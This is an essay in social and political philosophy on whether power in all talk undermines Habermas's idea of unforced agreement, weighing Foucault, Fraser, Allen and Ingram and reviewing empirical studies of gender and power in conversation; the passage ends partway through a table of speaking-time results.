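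A girl's parents might praise her for clearing the table while her brother goes out to play. At five she can't ask whether this is fair, because she is still learning from them what "fair" means. At thirty she is on a committee and volunteers again to take the minutes. Nobody pressured her, her colleagues would have accepted a refusal, and if asked why she does it, she will honestly say that she likes to be useful. By any test based only on the discussion, she agreed freely. But she would have felt selfish if she had kept quiet, and being considerate is a large part of how she sees herself.

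The same thing could happen again under the committee's existing rules, and better listeners would not help much, since the woman isn't trying to say anything that they fail to hear. Allen's objection therefore concerns the speaker as well as what she says. Allen argues that where language and family life are full of inequalities between the sexes, power may affect the abilities a woman would use to examine those inequalities. A woman could see clearly that a norm is unfair and still find it hard to give up, because her sense of herself depends on it.

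Allen uses Habermas's early work to suggest that the problem is widespread. In a 1974 essay, he wrote that families with a very unequal distribution of power tend to produce systematically distorted communication, in which people suppress a conflict and go on talking as if they agreed. Allen asks which heterosexual families do *not* have an unequal distribution of power. If few do not, she says, such distortion may be pervasive, and it becomes hard to know how far people can trust their own judgement that a conversation is free of it. She moves rather quickly from inequality to distortion, since one partner can earn more than the other without the couple having to suppress every quarrel. But Habermas largely dropped the subject after the mid-1970s and never worked out how people could tell which families have this problem.

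His answer to the general problem, in *The Future of Human Nature*, is that adolescents can make up for their earlier dependence by looking back critically at how their parents raised them. This answer has some merit. A boy who learns arithmetic from a teacher he fears can later check the sums himself. Fairness is harder to check, because nothing quite like counting can settle it, but the woman on the committee can compare what her parents asked of her with what they asked of her brother. She would then be using an idea she learned from them to criticize how they treated her. Many feminists must have done something similar, since they too grew up in families.

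Allen doesn't deny this. She rejects the assumption, which she attributes to Butler, that becoming a person always means becoming subordinate, and she insists that power over a child need not be oppressive. She claims that people's capacity for critical reflection is limited by how they acquired it, and may fail where they most need it. She relies mainly on other theorists to support this and offers little evidence about actual children, so it remains uncertain how often this capacity fails and for whom.

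### What Allen keeps of Habermas

Allen thinks people should keep asking each other for reasons and trying to judge for themselves, while accepting that power has shaped the standards they use. She prefers to "give up the demand for purity altogether" rather than treat all claims to validity as disguised power or try, as she thinks Habermas does, to keep validity entirely separate from power.

Here Allen follows the philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated much of Habermas's work. McCarthy agrees with Habermas that people can become aware of prejudices they had not noticed, but denies that they can become aware of all of them at once. Something in the background will always affect which argument seems better. He concludes that any agreement should stay open to challenge, and Allen thinks Foucault could have accepted this. Habermas could too, up to a point, since he also regarded real agreements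 as fallible.

Allen asks Habermas to give up more than that. He held that anyone who argues must make certain assumptions, whatever their culture. Allen, who takes part of her view from Maeve Cooke, regards the ideal of an agreement valid for everyone as belonging to modern Western life. People who live that life can't do without the ideal, but she doesn't think they can show that all human beings commit themselves to it just by talking. This concession makes little difference to the woman who takes the minutes. Her parents and colleagues share her culture and would all say they believe in treating men and women equally, so she can hold them to that. The concession would matter more if she had to argue with people who had never professed any such belief.

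## Whether a critic of power needs a standard of unforced agreement

Unlike Allen, Habermas doubted that a critic who shares Foucault's view of power can consistently ask anyone for reasons. He published the core of his case against Foucault in a German journal in autumn 1984, and an English translation followed as *The Genealogical Writing of History* (1986). The full version takes up two lectures in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1987). Foucault had died a few months before the German article appeared, so others have answered on his behalf.

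Habermas directs the lectures mainly at what Foucault called genealogies, a term Foucault took from Friedrich Nietzsche, who had written a history of morality. Foucault's genealogies of the 1970s trace prisons, psychiatry and ideas about sex to scattered practices and struggles. Habermas charges that Foucault claims to view the past from outside but sees it from his own time (presentism), undermines the truth of his own statements (relativism), and condemns modern institutions by norms he never states ("cryptonormativism").

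### The historian's standpoint

To explain the method he objects to, Habermas takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne, a friend of Foucault's. Late Roman rulers banned gladiatorial fights, and Veyne attributes the ban to a change in how they treated the people, rather than to the humane influence of Christianity. The rulers had looked after the people like sheep, and now they wanted to educate them like children, who shouldn't watch men kill each other for fun. On this approach, whatever Romans said for or against the games is only a by-product of how their rulers governed. Somebody in Rome may have argued that it is wrong to kill people for amusement. A historian who asks only what produced that argument will never ask whether it was a good one, although its being good may be part of the reason it convinced anyone.

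Habermas also argues that Foucault cannot get outside his own time. Foucault has to compare one period with another, and in his histories of madness, punishment and sexuality the earlier periods always lead up to the disciplinary methods he finds in the present. That is true, but it is a serious objection only to a historian who claims to have no standpoint. An epidemiologist may study the cholera epidemic of 1832 because of an outbreak in her own city and still count the deaths correctly.

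Habermas thinks Foucault did claim this, because he reads genealogy as an attempt at a science more objective than the ones it criticizes. Biebricher considers this the central misreading. In the 1960s Foucault did sometimes write as a detached observer, but as a genealogist he admitted that he was involved in the struggles he described. Biebricher traces the mistake to Habermas's reading of Nietzsche. Habermas separates a scientific Nietzsche from a philosophical one and links Foucault only to the scientific one, but both Nietzsche and Foucault mixed science and philosophy.

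### Power as a cause of knowledge and as its condition

Habermas's most original objection is that Foucault uses the word "power" in two senses. Sometimes he uses it empirically, for an ordinary cause. Historians can check in the archives, for example, whether prisons supplied psychiatrists with people to examine. At other times he uses it transcendentally, for a condition of knowledge, the role Kant gave to the mind. In this sense, power determines what can count as a true statement about a criminal.

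Evidence for the empirical statements does not establish the transcendental one. According to Habermas, *Discipline and Punish* shows only that people can use the human sciences to discipline others. Foucault would also have to show that methods of control are part of how these sciences define what they study, and therefore part of what their statements mean. It is also hard to hold both views at once, because if power sets the criteria for truth, it also set the criteria by which Foucault decided what his documents proved.

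Habermas thinks Foucault reached this position by reversing the ordinary idea that power depends on truth, so that truth depends on power instead. People who want to control something usually need true beliefs about it. A warden who is wrong about which prisoners will cause trouble, for example, may face a riot. The example only partly supports Habermas, since a false report can be very useful to a warden who only wants grounds for keeping somebody locked up, though even this warden has to know what the parole board will believe.

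Foucault said in 1984 that psychiatry's ties to institutions neither validate nor invalidate it. He was treating power as a cause, which avoided the objection but gave up the transcendental use of the concept. His histories can do without that use, because most of what they report about asylums and prisons concerns causes anyway, though they then pose less of a threat to reason in general.

### What a critic cannot consistently assert

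The charge of relativism bears directly on the claim that power enters all discourse. Habermas reads Foucault as holding that claims to truth amount to nothing more than the effects of power they have. If so, this must hold for Foucault's own books, and readers have no reason to prefer them to the sciences he attacks. Habermas's objection is that Foucault commits a performative contradiction: the content of what he asserts conflicts with what he presupposes in asserting it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

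1. A critic asserts that whenever people accept a statement as true, power makes them accept it, and reasons never do.
2. On Habermas's account, to assert something is to claim that it is true and to offer reasons for it if anyone asks.
3. So the critic is asking her hearers to accept her statement on the strength of the reasons for it.
4. Her statement also applies to itself. If it is true, nobody can accept it on the strength of reasons.
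5. So she is asking for something that, according to her, nobody can give. She has to withdraw the statement, narrow it, or stop offering it as true.

This does not prove the statement false. A man at the bottom of a well who shouts "Nobody can hear me!" is doing something odd, but he may be right. Anyone who hears him, though, knows he is wrong. Similarly, anyone who accepts the critic's statement because she has argued well for it is a counterexample to it. The statement might be true, but nobody could ever come to believe it for good reasons.

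A critic can try to avoid the trap by borrowing standards she doesn't endorse. She might tell a group of judges that, by their own rules of evidence, their verdicts depend on how rich the defendants are. This is a legitimate argument, and it may embarrass the judges. But it only works on judges who can follow the evidence to a conclusion they dislike, so it can hardly show that reasons never move anyone.

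Foucault probably never held the claim that this argument refutes. One of the most damaging quotations Habermas uses against him, "all knowledge rests upon injustice", comes from an essay in which Foucault explains Nietzsche's views, and Habermas remarks that Foucault professes such views only when he writes about Nietzsche. Foucault rejected them in the 1984 interview.

Weaker claims about power survive because the people who make them can apply them to their own words. A sociologist can tell her students that power affects every conversation, including her lecture, which they write down partly because she marks their exams. Her evidence may still be good. Foucault could say that institutions decide which questions people take seriously, and add that he was speaking as a professor at one of them, the Collège de France. Mouffe can expect that a consensus in favour of her own theory would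 exclude somebody. McCarthy can doubt that any agreement is entirely free of power, including agreement with him, much as an author can write in her preface that the book must contain mistakes and still stand by every chapter.

So the contradiction refutes the claim that only power, never reasons, produces assent. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that power always influences assent alongside reasons, even if it often has more influence than they do. Most of the critics in this dispute need only the weaker claim.

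The argument also gives Habermas's ideal less support than one might expect. People who argue may have to assume that only reasons count in their discussion, although no discussion will ever be like that. Their assumption is no evidence for the ideal, just as people who pray assume that somebody hears them without this being evidence that anybody does. It also doesn't follow that the rules of argument are the right rules for an institution. A guard who argues with a prisoner about football commits himself to listening to reasons about football, but not to giving the prisoner a say in when the lights go out.

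Joseph Heath, who defends a version of Habermas's theory, accepts part of this in *The Two Nightmares of Jürgen Habermas* (2026), his obituary of Habermas for the magazine Persuasion. Habermas grew up under the Nazis and believed in them until 1945. He later wanted to know what could have helped a boy in a Hitler Youth camp work out that he was on the wrong side, and whether a regime could take that away. He based his answer on how people communicate. Heath writes that this answer "does not prove" commitments such as equality "to be correct", and that it would not convince a Nazi. He thinks it shows only that these commitments are not arbitrary.

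### Fraser's question

A critic of power may be consistent and still be unable to say what is wrong with power. Fraser (1981) raised this objection against Foucault in *Foucault on Modern Power* before Habermas did, and Habermas quotes her: "Why is struggle preferable to submission? Why ought domination to be resisted?"

Fraser thinks Foucault learned a great deal by setting aside the usual question of whether power is legitimate and looking at how it works. People who thought of power as belonging to the state or to employers had not looked for it in schools, clinics and families. Foucault found it there, which gave them grounds to treat what happens in those places as a political matter. But terms like "subjugation" and "the disciplinary society" are not neutral, and Fraser tries several ways of making sense of his use of them.

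Foucault said in interviews that he was describing a war, which would make "domination" a military term with no judgement in it. Fraser answers that military analysts usually say who is fighting whom, which Foucault declined to do, and that describing a battle gives no one a reason to join either side. She also considers whether he had set aside only the liberal norms of rights and limits on government and had others of his own, but she finds none. Or he may have relied on liberal norms himself. The obvious objection to the society in *Discipline and Punish* is that it manages people like objects and violates their dignity and autonomy. But Foucault could not openly make this objection, because he tended to treat the liberal norms behind it as instruments of domination.

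Fraser blames part of the trouble on how broadly Foucault used the word "power". He applied it both to the rules that decide what counts as a proper scientific statement and to forcing information out of people. Every practice needs some constraints, so nobody can object to the rules merely because they constrain, but people could do without forced confessions. She complains that he wrote as if Weber and his successors had never distinguished authority, force, violence, domination and legitimation.

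Habermas argues that the missing norms also distorted Foucault's history. Once *Discipline and Punish* reaches the modern period, he says, it leaves out criminal law and procedure and the legal regulation of prisons, so a reader would hardly learn that defendants had gained new protections. Habermas notes that Foucault campaigned for legal rights in prisons. Foucault evidently thought prisoners were better off with these rights, but his history does not allow for that judgement.

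Fraser says that Foucault needs "normative notions of some kind", which is a weaker requirement than Habermas's standard of unforced agreement. These notions need not involve agreement at all, since a person can object to flogging because it hurts.

### Showing that things could be otherwise

Foucault offers a reply of sorts in an interview quoted in Biebricher's *Habermas and Foucault* (2007). He refuses to tell his readers "this is good and this is not" and would rather describe how things have gone, in a way that shows where someone could attack them. There is some sense in this, since prisoners on strike don't need a philosopher to tell them that beatings are wrong, but they may want to know which official depends on whose report. However, the same information would help the prison governor break the strike. Foucault plainly did not write for governors, so Fraser can ask why he chose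 the prisoners' side. Biebricher proposes using Habermas's theory of democracy to help people judge whether a government is legitimate, and Foucault's analysis to help them find its weak points.

Foucault's defenders have a better answer, which is that genealogies change what readers think is possible. In the mid-eighteenth century, European courts mostly fined, whipped, banished or hanged people. A hundred years later they sent most serious offenders to prison, and many people now find it hard to imagine anything else. A reader who learns this can no longer accept prisons because there has never been an alternative. Foucault needs no universal standard to remove that reason. In a passage of *The Subject and Power* reproduced on foucault.info, he likewise argues that every society has power relations, but that this does not make the existing ones necessary.

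By itself, such a history doesn't tell us what to change, since anaesthesia and laws against child labour are also fairly recent and might never have come about. The history of prisons reopens the question of how to punish people but leaves us to answer it. The history also has to be true. If Foucault had made up the old sentences, a reader who had changed her mind about prisons would feel cheated, because she thought he was giving her reasons. So even this modest kind of criticism relies on a difference between convincing people and manipulating them.

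Biebricher might resist this conclusion, because he thinks genealogies work partly by rhetoric. Foucault exaggerates, generalizes drastically and chooses alarming words, and he once said that he had "never written anything but fictions", though he denied that truth was absent from them. Biebricher argues that relativism is not a serious problem for a writer who claims so little. But a writer who frightens his readers into a new view of prisons is acting strategically in Habermas's sense, and he deceives them if he lets them believe that the documents alone support that view.

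Biebricher answers that Habermas uses rhetoric too, and cites Romand Coles, who points out that Habermas writes of people "reaching" a consensus, as though it had been waiting for them. "Forging" a consensus would sound less attractive. Coles is right about the verb, but Habermas's argument would be the same if the verb were replaced throughout. Foucault's histories should also be judged by whether their arguments depend on their wording. His evidence about how prisons came to replace other punishments would still be convincing in a duller style, but his suggestion that all of modern society resembles a prison might not be.

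Tully (2008), in *To think and act differently*, relies less on style. He thinks Foucault reworked his approach in ways that answer objections from Habermas and others. He also applies their criticism to Habermas, as the subtitle of an earlier version of the chapter, in a collection edited by Ashenden and Owen, suggests: "Foucault's Four Reciprocal Objections to Habermas' Theory". Tully argues that Habermas, like Foucault, writes from a particular time and place, because people always argue about ethics within some context and cannot reach conclusions that hold for everyone. This is a fair response to the charge of presentism, but it does not answer Fraser, since two people who both argue from within a context may still have to tell each other why a prison is unjust. If Foucault had to rework his approach, the objections presumably had some force against his earlier books.

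### What the critic has to compare

Foucault developed his distinction between power and domination most fully after Fraser had written her essay, and it answers part of her complaint. Guards have power over inmates in every prison. But inmates who can appeal, complain and elect representatives have more room to change how the guards treat them, so by Foucault's measure they suffer less domination. To prefer such a prison, he has to value freedom, which is a rather liberal norm. He can hold that norm without contradiction as long as he stops treating liberal norms as mere instruments of domination.

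The measure still gives odd results in some cases. A baby can do very little to change its relationship with its parents, but nobody should want to abolish that relationship. A swindler's victim can walk away at any time but has still been wronged. To deal with such cases, a critic needs to ask something more about the people on the weaker side. She might ask how much they suffer, or whether they could accept the arrangement if they knew all about it and were free to refuse. She needs something like Habermas's standard only for the second question.

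Whether a critic of power needs a standard of unforced agreement depends on what she is criticizing. Nobody defends a flogging by saying that the prisoner agreed to it, so his pain is enough to condemn it. But the employee who calls staying late team spirit and the woman who always volunteers to take the minutes say they are content, and anyone who defends the arrangement will point to that. A critic who thinks power produced their contentment has to explain what is missing from it, and for that she needs some idea of how they might have answered if they had been freer to refuse. Fraser and Allen therefore need the contrast between forced and unforced agreement more than Foucault does when he describes torture.

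The critic can use this contrast without having a perfect discussion in mind. Suppose all the staff approve the late shifts when the manager asks for a show of hands, but two thirds vote against the shifts in a secret ballot a week later. The ballot isn't free of power either, since the manager wrote the question and some staff may doubt that their votes are secret. But unless something else changed during the week, the difference between the two votes is good evidence that some staff raised their hands because the manager was watching.

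## Whether power in all talk makes all talk strategic

A reader of Foucault might conclude that no agreement is ever unforced. On this view, power enters all talk, and to exercise power is to try to get one's way, so people who seem to be seeking agreement are really acting strategically, whether or not they know it. If this argument were sound, the contrast between forced and unforced agreement would be useless, and nothing would count as communicative action. Fraser and Allen also could not say what is wrong with an agreement that power has produced.

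### Four versions of the claim

People who say that power enters all discourse may mean at least four things:

- Power affects who gets to speak and whom listeners believe.
- Every exchange mixes the wish for agreement with other motives.
- Power has formed the speakers and the standards by which they judge reasons.
- Every utterance is a move to get one's way.

Foucault's 1970 lecture and the work of Young, Sanders and Langton support the claim that power affects who gets a hearing. But the chairman who ignored the woman from the lay-by may have been honestly trying to find out whether the county should close the ward.

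Fraser comes closest to the claim about mixed motives, since she finds both shared norms and calculation in families, markets and offices. But her claim is about these settings, not about every remark people make in them. Flyvbjerg says that people may seek agreement and protect their interests in the same conversation, but he wants researchers to find out when they do. Foucault, Mouffe and Allen all hold that power helps to form speakers and their standards. This is the critics' most far-reaching claim, because honest speakers and patient listeners would not be enough to remove that influence.

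None of the main critics plainly asserts that every utterance is an attempt to get one's way. In Mouffe's account, political adversaries are attached to liberty and equality, and Allen wants people to go on asking each other for reasons. Foucault comes closest in *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, where he says that "power is games of strategy" and that the freer people are with each other, the more they want to control each other's conduct. His examples include love affairs, and he sees nothing evil in lovers taking turns at having power over each other. But he is describing power relations, which he distinguished from communication. In the interview on polemics, in a passage that Ingram quotes, he describes a serious discussion in which the person asking questions has a right to remain unconvinced, to ask for more information and to point out faulty reasoning.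 This suggests he didn't think all questions were manoeuvres.

One can also argue for the strong claim without mentioning power, on the grounds that anyone who speaks wants something, if only to be understood, and is therefore always out to succeed. This stretches "succeed" too far. Suppose a woman wants her brother to see that they can't afford the repairs on their parents' house, and to agree to sell it for that reason. Forging the surveyor's report might get her the sale, which would satisfy someone who wanted only that, but it wouldn't get her the agreement she wanted.

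### From power to strategy

Foucault defines the exercise of power as action upon other people's actions, and nearly all talk affects what other people do. But this does not make all talk strategic, because Foucault's definition does not specify the speaker's orientation. Talk is strategic when the speaker treats the listener as a factor to be influenced for the sake of her own aim. She may instead exercise power only as a side effect of what she says. Even when she does aim to change what the listener does, she can let him judge her reasons, as the manager can when she openly asks the employee to stay late.

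In the 1984 interview, Foucault calls power relations strategies. If "strategy" had only one meaning, finding power in all talk would be enough to show that all talk is strategic. Two years earlier, in *The Subject and Power*, he had distinguished three meanings: the means someone chooses for any end, the way a player seeks an advantage by anticipating what the others will do and what they expect of him, and the methods that force an opponent in a fight to give up. Foucault says these meanings come together in war and in games, which he calls a very special type of situation, and that we have to distinguish them elsewhere.

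Habermas's strategic action is closest to what the anticipating player does. A doctor who picks simple words to explain a dose also has a strategy, in the sense that she has chosen a means to an end, but that doesn't make her at all like the player. Almost everything people say involves strategy in that sense.

### Four conversations

Foucault defines power so broadly that it is nearly everywhere, so a narrower definition is more helpful here. Power in the narrower sense is a standing advantage that lets one person affect another's choices much more than the reverse. Power in this sense and strategy can each occur without the other.

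A teacher is explaining to a class of eleven-year-olds that 0.3 is more than 0.25. Several think it is less, because 3 is less than 25, so she draws a bar, divides it into tenths and then hundredths, and asks them to shade in both numbers. She has a good deal of power over the children, since she chose the topic, decides who speaks and will mark Friday's test, and they can't leave. But she is trying to get them to understand why 0.3 is more, and she would be disappointed if a girl wrote down the right answer just to please her. Habermas can explain that disappointment better than Foucault can. Foucault can explain more about how the lesson came to take this form, such as why the children sit in rows and why their marks follow them to their next school. He could also warn that some of the children who say they understand are only behaving well, and Habermas would have to agree that their "yes"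 is poor evidence of understanding.

The school may judge the teacher by the test results, which gives her a second motive. This doesn't by itself make her explanation strategic, since according to Ingram, Habermas sees a contradiction only when people pursue success and understanding on the same level. We could find out whether she does so if the two aims required different teaching. A teacher who cared only about results would be content if the children learned to add a zero to 0.3 and compare 30 with 25, without understanding why this works. In most lessons the same teaching serves both aims, so nobody, including the teacher, learns which mattered more. Habermas also acknowledged borderline cases, such as a politician's rousing speech, in which the speaker seeks understanding only with reservations. But even if every conversation mixed motives, it wouldn't follow that every conversation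 was strategic.

In another case, two dealers of similar wealth and experience are haggling over a clock. The seller bluffs that another buyer is coming at four. Neither dealer has a standing advantage, and next week the other one may be bluffing. If there really were another buyer, the seller could say the same words with the same effect on the next offer. So we can't tell the honest remark from the bluff just by looking at how one dealer's action affects the other's. Habermas can tell them apart because the bluff works only as long as the seller hides what he is doing.

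He has more trouble saying whether the bluff is wrong, since dealers expect it of each other. According to Biebricher's *Habermas and Foucault*, Habermas observed in 1981 that the law allows people to act purely for their own success within its limits, but he did not explicitly accept that such conduct can be legitimate as well as legal until his later book on law, *Between Facts and Norms*.

When a manager tells an employee that he will get no shifts next month if he goes home, power and strategy are both obvious. Habermas can explain why the employee hasn't agreed to anything if he stays, but doesn't explain why the threat works. The employee could threaten to resign, and in a city where every firm is short of staff, that might worry the manager more than her threat worries him. To understand why he gives in, we need to know about rents, wages and other employers, and Foucault's way of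 studying power would lead us to look for these.

In a final example, three friends are planning a week's walking. One wants mountains, another has a bad knee, and the third can't spend much. They settle on a coastal path with a bus along the road. On Habermas's account, they will probably keep to the plan because each accepted it for reasons that will still hold in bad weather. Foucault can say that each of them acted on the others' actions, which is true but explains very little. A critic might suspect that the friend who owns the car always gets his way. The others can check this by recalling where they went in previous years. If they have all given way about equally often, a critic who still insists that power decided the plan should say what would count as its absence.

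### When sincere talk serves an unequal order

A critic can reply that the arithmetic lesson was too easy a case. Suppose the same teacher also advises parents on which secondary school would suit their child. She thinks that children whose parents work long hours will struggle at the more academic school because nobody will be at home to help them, so she tends to recommend the other school, even when their marks are just as good as other children's. She explains her reasons honestly, and the parents find them sensible and agree. Over twenty years, her advice keeps dozens of cleaners' and drivers' children out of the school that leads to university. The critic argues that a deliberate effort to reserve that school for the middle class would hardly have been more effective, so it shouldn't matter that nobody intended this result. On this view, sincere speech that serves an unequal order is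 strategic in its effects, and Habermas misses this because he looks at speakers' aims.

The critic is right that the pattern is unfair and that the parents' agreement doesn't excuse it. But "strategic" was meant to describe the pursuit of an aim, and "strategic in its effects" leaves that out. A drought can serve the interests of grain dealers without being a strategy. The difference also matters in practice. Suppose a colleague gives the same advice because the head of the academic school wants to keep places for donors' children. If someone shows both teachers figures on how children with equal marks from different homes get on there, the honest teacher may change her advice. The colleague never based his advice on how the children would do, so the figures give him no reason to change it, and anyone trying to reform the system would have to deal with him differently.

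Foucault's own work may show how hard it is to explain large patterns by people's strategies. In *The Critique of Power*, the German philosopher Axel Honneth argues that Foucault began with struggles among actors who each try to get the better of the others, but could not explain from these struggles how complex structures of domination form and last. According to Honneth, Foucault then had to treat power as a property of social systems that expands by itself. If Honneth is right, Foucault's account of large-scale domination gives us no reason to think that people talking within such a system are acting strategically.

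Habermas has an answer for some sincere talk that serves an unequal order. He classes it as systematically distorted communication, which, as Alan Gross puts it, is about self-deception. This category fits the manager whose temper has taught her staff not to refuse, because she pursues her aim by means she doesn't admit to herself. It doesn't fit the teacher, who isn't hiding any aim from herself and is simply mistaken about which children will cope. Habermas would have to say that she and the parents rely on an assumption they have never examined, and encourage them to examine it. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the category doesn't cover all the cases that worry his critics.

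### Distortion that the speakers cannot detect

Even where the category applies, it creates a problem for Habermas's method. He works out what people presuppose in argument from what competent speakers know about their own practice, and that knowledge is less reliable if people can be sincerely wrong about whether they are seeking agreement. If Allen is right that distortion may be pervasive in families, many of those speakers acquired their knowledge in distorted conversations.

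So the critics are right that speakers' own testimony can't settle the matter. But limits on what speakers can know don't show that all talk is strategic. People can't taste lead in tap water, but some tap water has no lead in it. Habermas also can't prove that some communication is undistorted by arguing that the idea of distortion requires it. All communication might be distorted, just as all flat maps of the earth are.

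Outsiders can sometimes detect what the speakers can't, but Ingram, following Foucault, points out that psychoanalysts and critical theorists also exercise power when they act as experts. If a sociologist tells the office staff that their team spirit is really fear, and takes their denials as further proof, she is treating them much as the psychiatrist treated the prisoner. She can avoid this by giving them evidence they can check, such as the fact that nobody who regularly went home on time has ever been promoted, and by listening if they have a better explanation. She would then be seeking their agreement, in Habermas's sense, about whether their earlier agreement was distorted. A critic who thought that nobody could detect such distortion would have to explain how she had detected it herself.

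### Ingram's attempt at a reconciliation

Ingram thinks Habermas and Foucault misunderstood each other and that their theories are complementary. Most commentators say Habermas bases social criticism on communication free of power, and Foucault on strategic action conditioned by power. Ingram calls this view "grossly misleading". He argues that Habermas's communicative action and Foucault's strategic action must each include something like the other.

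He illustrates this with promises. Suppose a man offers to drive his neighbour to the hospital on Tuesday. She could already take the bus or ask her sister, but now she has another option and has to respond to his offer, if only by declining it. In Foucault's terms, he has structured the field of her possible actions, though he hasn't manipulated her. But as Habermas stresses, his offer makes sense as a promise only if she is free to turn it down. Ingram adds, following Kant, that a man who never meant to come could deceive her only because people normally expect others to keep their promises.

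This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that power in Foucault's sense rules out honest agreement, but it does less to reconcile Foucault's idea of strategy with Habermas's. Ingram likens Foucault's strategic relations to play as the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer described it, a back-and-forth that no player fully controls. Habermas wanted to exclude from communicative action the speaker who treats her hearer as a factor to be influenced, and he had no need to exclude play of this kind. The neighbour who means to come on Tuesday is still doing something different from the one who doesn't. Ingram also concludes that power and free consent make each other possible. His example shows that promising requires a hearer who is free to refuse, but not that every free agreement requires somebody to exercise power, unless any remark that gives people a new option counts as power.

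Ingram has better evidence in Habermas's own changes of mind. In 1981, Habermas drew a sharp line between commands that rest on a threat and commands that rest on moral authority. In a later reply to critics, he accepted that there is "a continuum" between merely customary power and power that has become normative authority. Ingram points out that children first learn a rule such as "Tell the truth!" as an order backed by punishment. Fear of punishment probably gives way to respect for the rule gradually.

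Habermas also revised his view of hints. He had once thought of the unannounced effects of speech as strategic additions to it, but he came to accept that people can communicate indirectly and that conversation often depends on this. A host who starts collecting the glasses at midnight hopes his guests will realize how late it is, and he would admit this if they asked. By contrast, the man who tells a long story to keep a guest from leaving has to conceal his purpose. Habermas's revisions make some remarks harder to classify, but they don't affect clear cases such as the teacher's explanation or the dealer's bluff.

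### How pure Habermas wanted communication to be

Allen charges that Habermas wants to keep communication free of strategic power. The charge is wrong if it means he thought people actually talk that way, or that they always should. He never expected real discussions to live up to his ideal, and as Ingram points out, he denied that they should. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, shouldn't wait for the drivers to agree on which of them will go. Ingram thinks the ideal at most entitles people to question an agreement they have already reached.

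Habermas did insist on purity in one respect, holding that a threat or a bribe adds nothing to the reasons for a claim. If the manager is right that it is the employee's turn to stay late, she would still be right if she had no power to dismiss him. Allen need not reject this, and without it she would struggle to explain what is wrong with an agreement reached out of fear.

Her charge works better against the hope that people can keep validity and power apart in practice. The teacher gave her reasons to the parents who took her advice, and nobody threatened or deceived them. But she and the parents had all learned to think that a child needs a parent at home in the afternoon to do well at an academic school. The school helps make this true by ending at three and setting two hours of homework, which suits some families much better than others. The parents and the teacher could talk without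 any strategic action and still never question the school's timetable.

Foucault thought that people could challenge such assumptions from within. In the 1984 interview, his example is the ecological movement, which often opposed technologies backed by science, but did so by appealing to its own knowledge of nature. Similarly, a father who drives a bus might accept that children need help with their homework and ask why the school can't keep a room open for it until six.

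## What studies of conversation and deliberation have measured

Sociologists, political scientists and computer scientists have measured how long people speak in real conversations, how often others interrupt them and whether anyone changes their mind. Most of their results bear on the claim that power affects who gets to speak and whom listeners believe. A recording shows how long people talk, but not what they want or how they came to want it.

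### Couples at home and strangers

Fraser relied on the sociologist Pamela Fishman for her remarks about husbands and wives. In *Interaction* (1978), Fishman studied fifty-two hours of everyday conversation recorded by three couples. The women asked almost three times as many questions as the men. They also used the opening "D'ya know what?" twice as often, as children often do with adults. The usual answer, "What?", gives the speaker permission to go on. Fishman concluded that women do more of the work of keeping a conversation going, and that this reflects power relations between the sexes.

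Three couples is a very small sample, and it is not obvious what a count of questions measures. A barrister in cross-examination, for example, asks nearly all the questions but is not the weaker party. Fishman's reading is more plausible for the openings, because people who expect to be heard don't need to ask for attention.

Several studies from the 1970s also reported that men interrupted women much more than women interrupted men. Later reviews found a smaller difference. Kristin Anderson and Campbell Leaper pooled 43 studies in 1998 and found that men interrupted more, but only by about 0.15 of a standard deviation. The difference was roughly twice as large for intrusive interruptions, which take the floor away from the speaker. People also interrupt to agree or to help someone find a word, so counting all interruptions alike only partly measures what Fraser was worried about.

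The setting also matters. *Conversational Shift Work* examines how men and women who have just met change the subject. Most changes were joint efforts or responses to a topic that had run out, but when one person seemed to change the subject alone, that person was a man. Pillon, Degauquier and Duquesne describe an earlier study in which men argued and made suggestions more than women when people spoke in separate, unconnected turns, but women did both more than men when the talk was informal and everyone cared equally about the subject. Results like these make it risky to generalize from three couples. They don't count against the claim that power affects who gets a hearing, because that claim doesn't require men to dominate every conversation.

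### Echoing people with more power

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's style without noticing. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, tested whether they do this more with powerful people. They looked at 240,436 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,389 exchanges between justices and lawyers in 204 cases before the US Supreme Court. They ignored what people were talking about and counted only words with little meaning of their own, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. For each kind of word, they measured how far one person's use of it raises the chance that the other will use it in the very next reply:

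coordination = P(reply contains it, given that the previous remark did) − P(reply contains it)

Suppose a lawyer uses a conjunction in 70 percent of all his replies to the justices, but in 75 percent of his replies to remarks that contain one. His score is the difference, five points. The score would be zero if the justices' wording had no effect on his.

Lawyers echoed justices' use of words such as prepositions more than justices echoed theirs, and they echoed the Chief Justice more than the other justices. They also echoed the justices who later voted against them more than those who voted for them. Justices who voted against the lawyers had echoed them less than justices who voted for them, so a justice's echoing slightly predicted the vote.

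On Wikipedia, editors echoed administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors, more than they echoed anyone else. But administrators also echoed other people more than ordinary editors did, the opposite of what Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had expected. Administrators are elected, and future winners echoed people more even before their election. After they were promoted, they echoed others less, and others echoed them more. This comparison is the most convincing part of the research because it follows the same people as their power changes.

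So power can affect details of speech that speakers don't control and readers hardly notice. Two people who knew Wikipedia well read such exchanges and tried to identify the higher-status editor. They were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This supports the critics' doubts about how much speakers know about their own conversations. It doesn't make the lawyers' talk strategic in Habermas's sense, because they don't choose their conjunctions in order to win.

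The finding about hostile justices also depends on a definition of power. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues take from sociology the idea that needing something from another person gives that person power over you to that extent, and they count the need to convince an opponent. By that standard, anyone who argues with someone who disagrees is at a disadvantage in power from the start. Habermas could describe the same lawyer as someone who wants the justice's assent, can't force it, and therefore listens closely.

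### Groups of five

Young and Sanders expected discussion to favour people who were already better off, even when everyone had the same formal right to speak. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) tested this in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* with 470 people, whom they randomly assigned to 94 groups of five with anywhere from no women to five. Each group had to choose the most just way of sharing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. A roll of dice determined whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Separate microphone tracks recorded how long each person spoke. An equal share would have been 20 percent of the speaking time.

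| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
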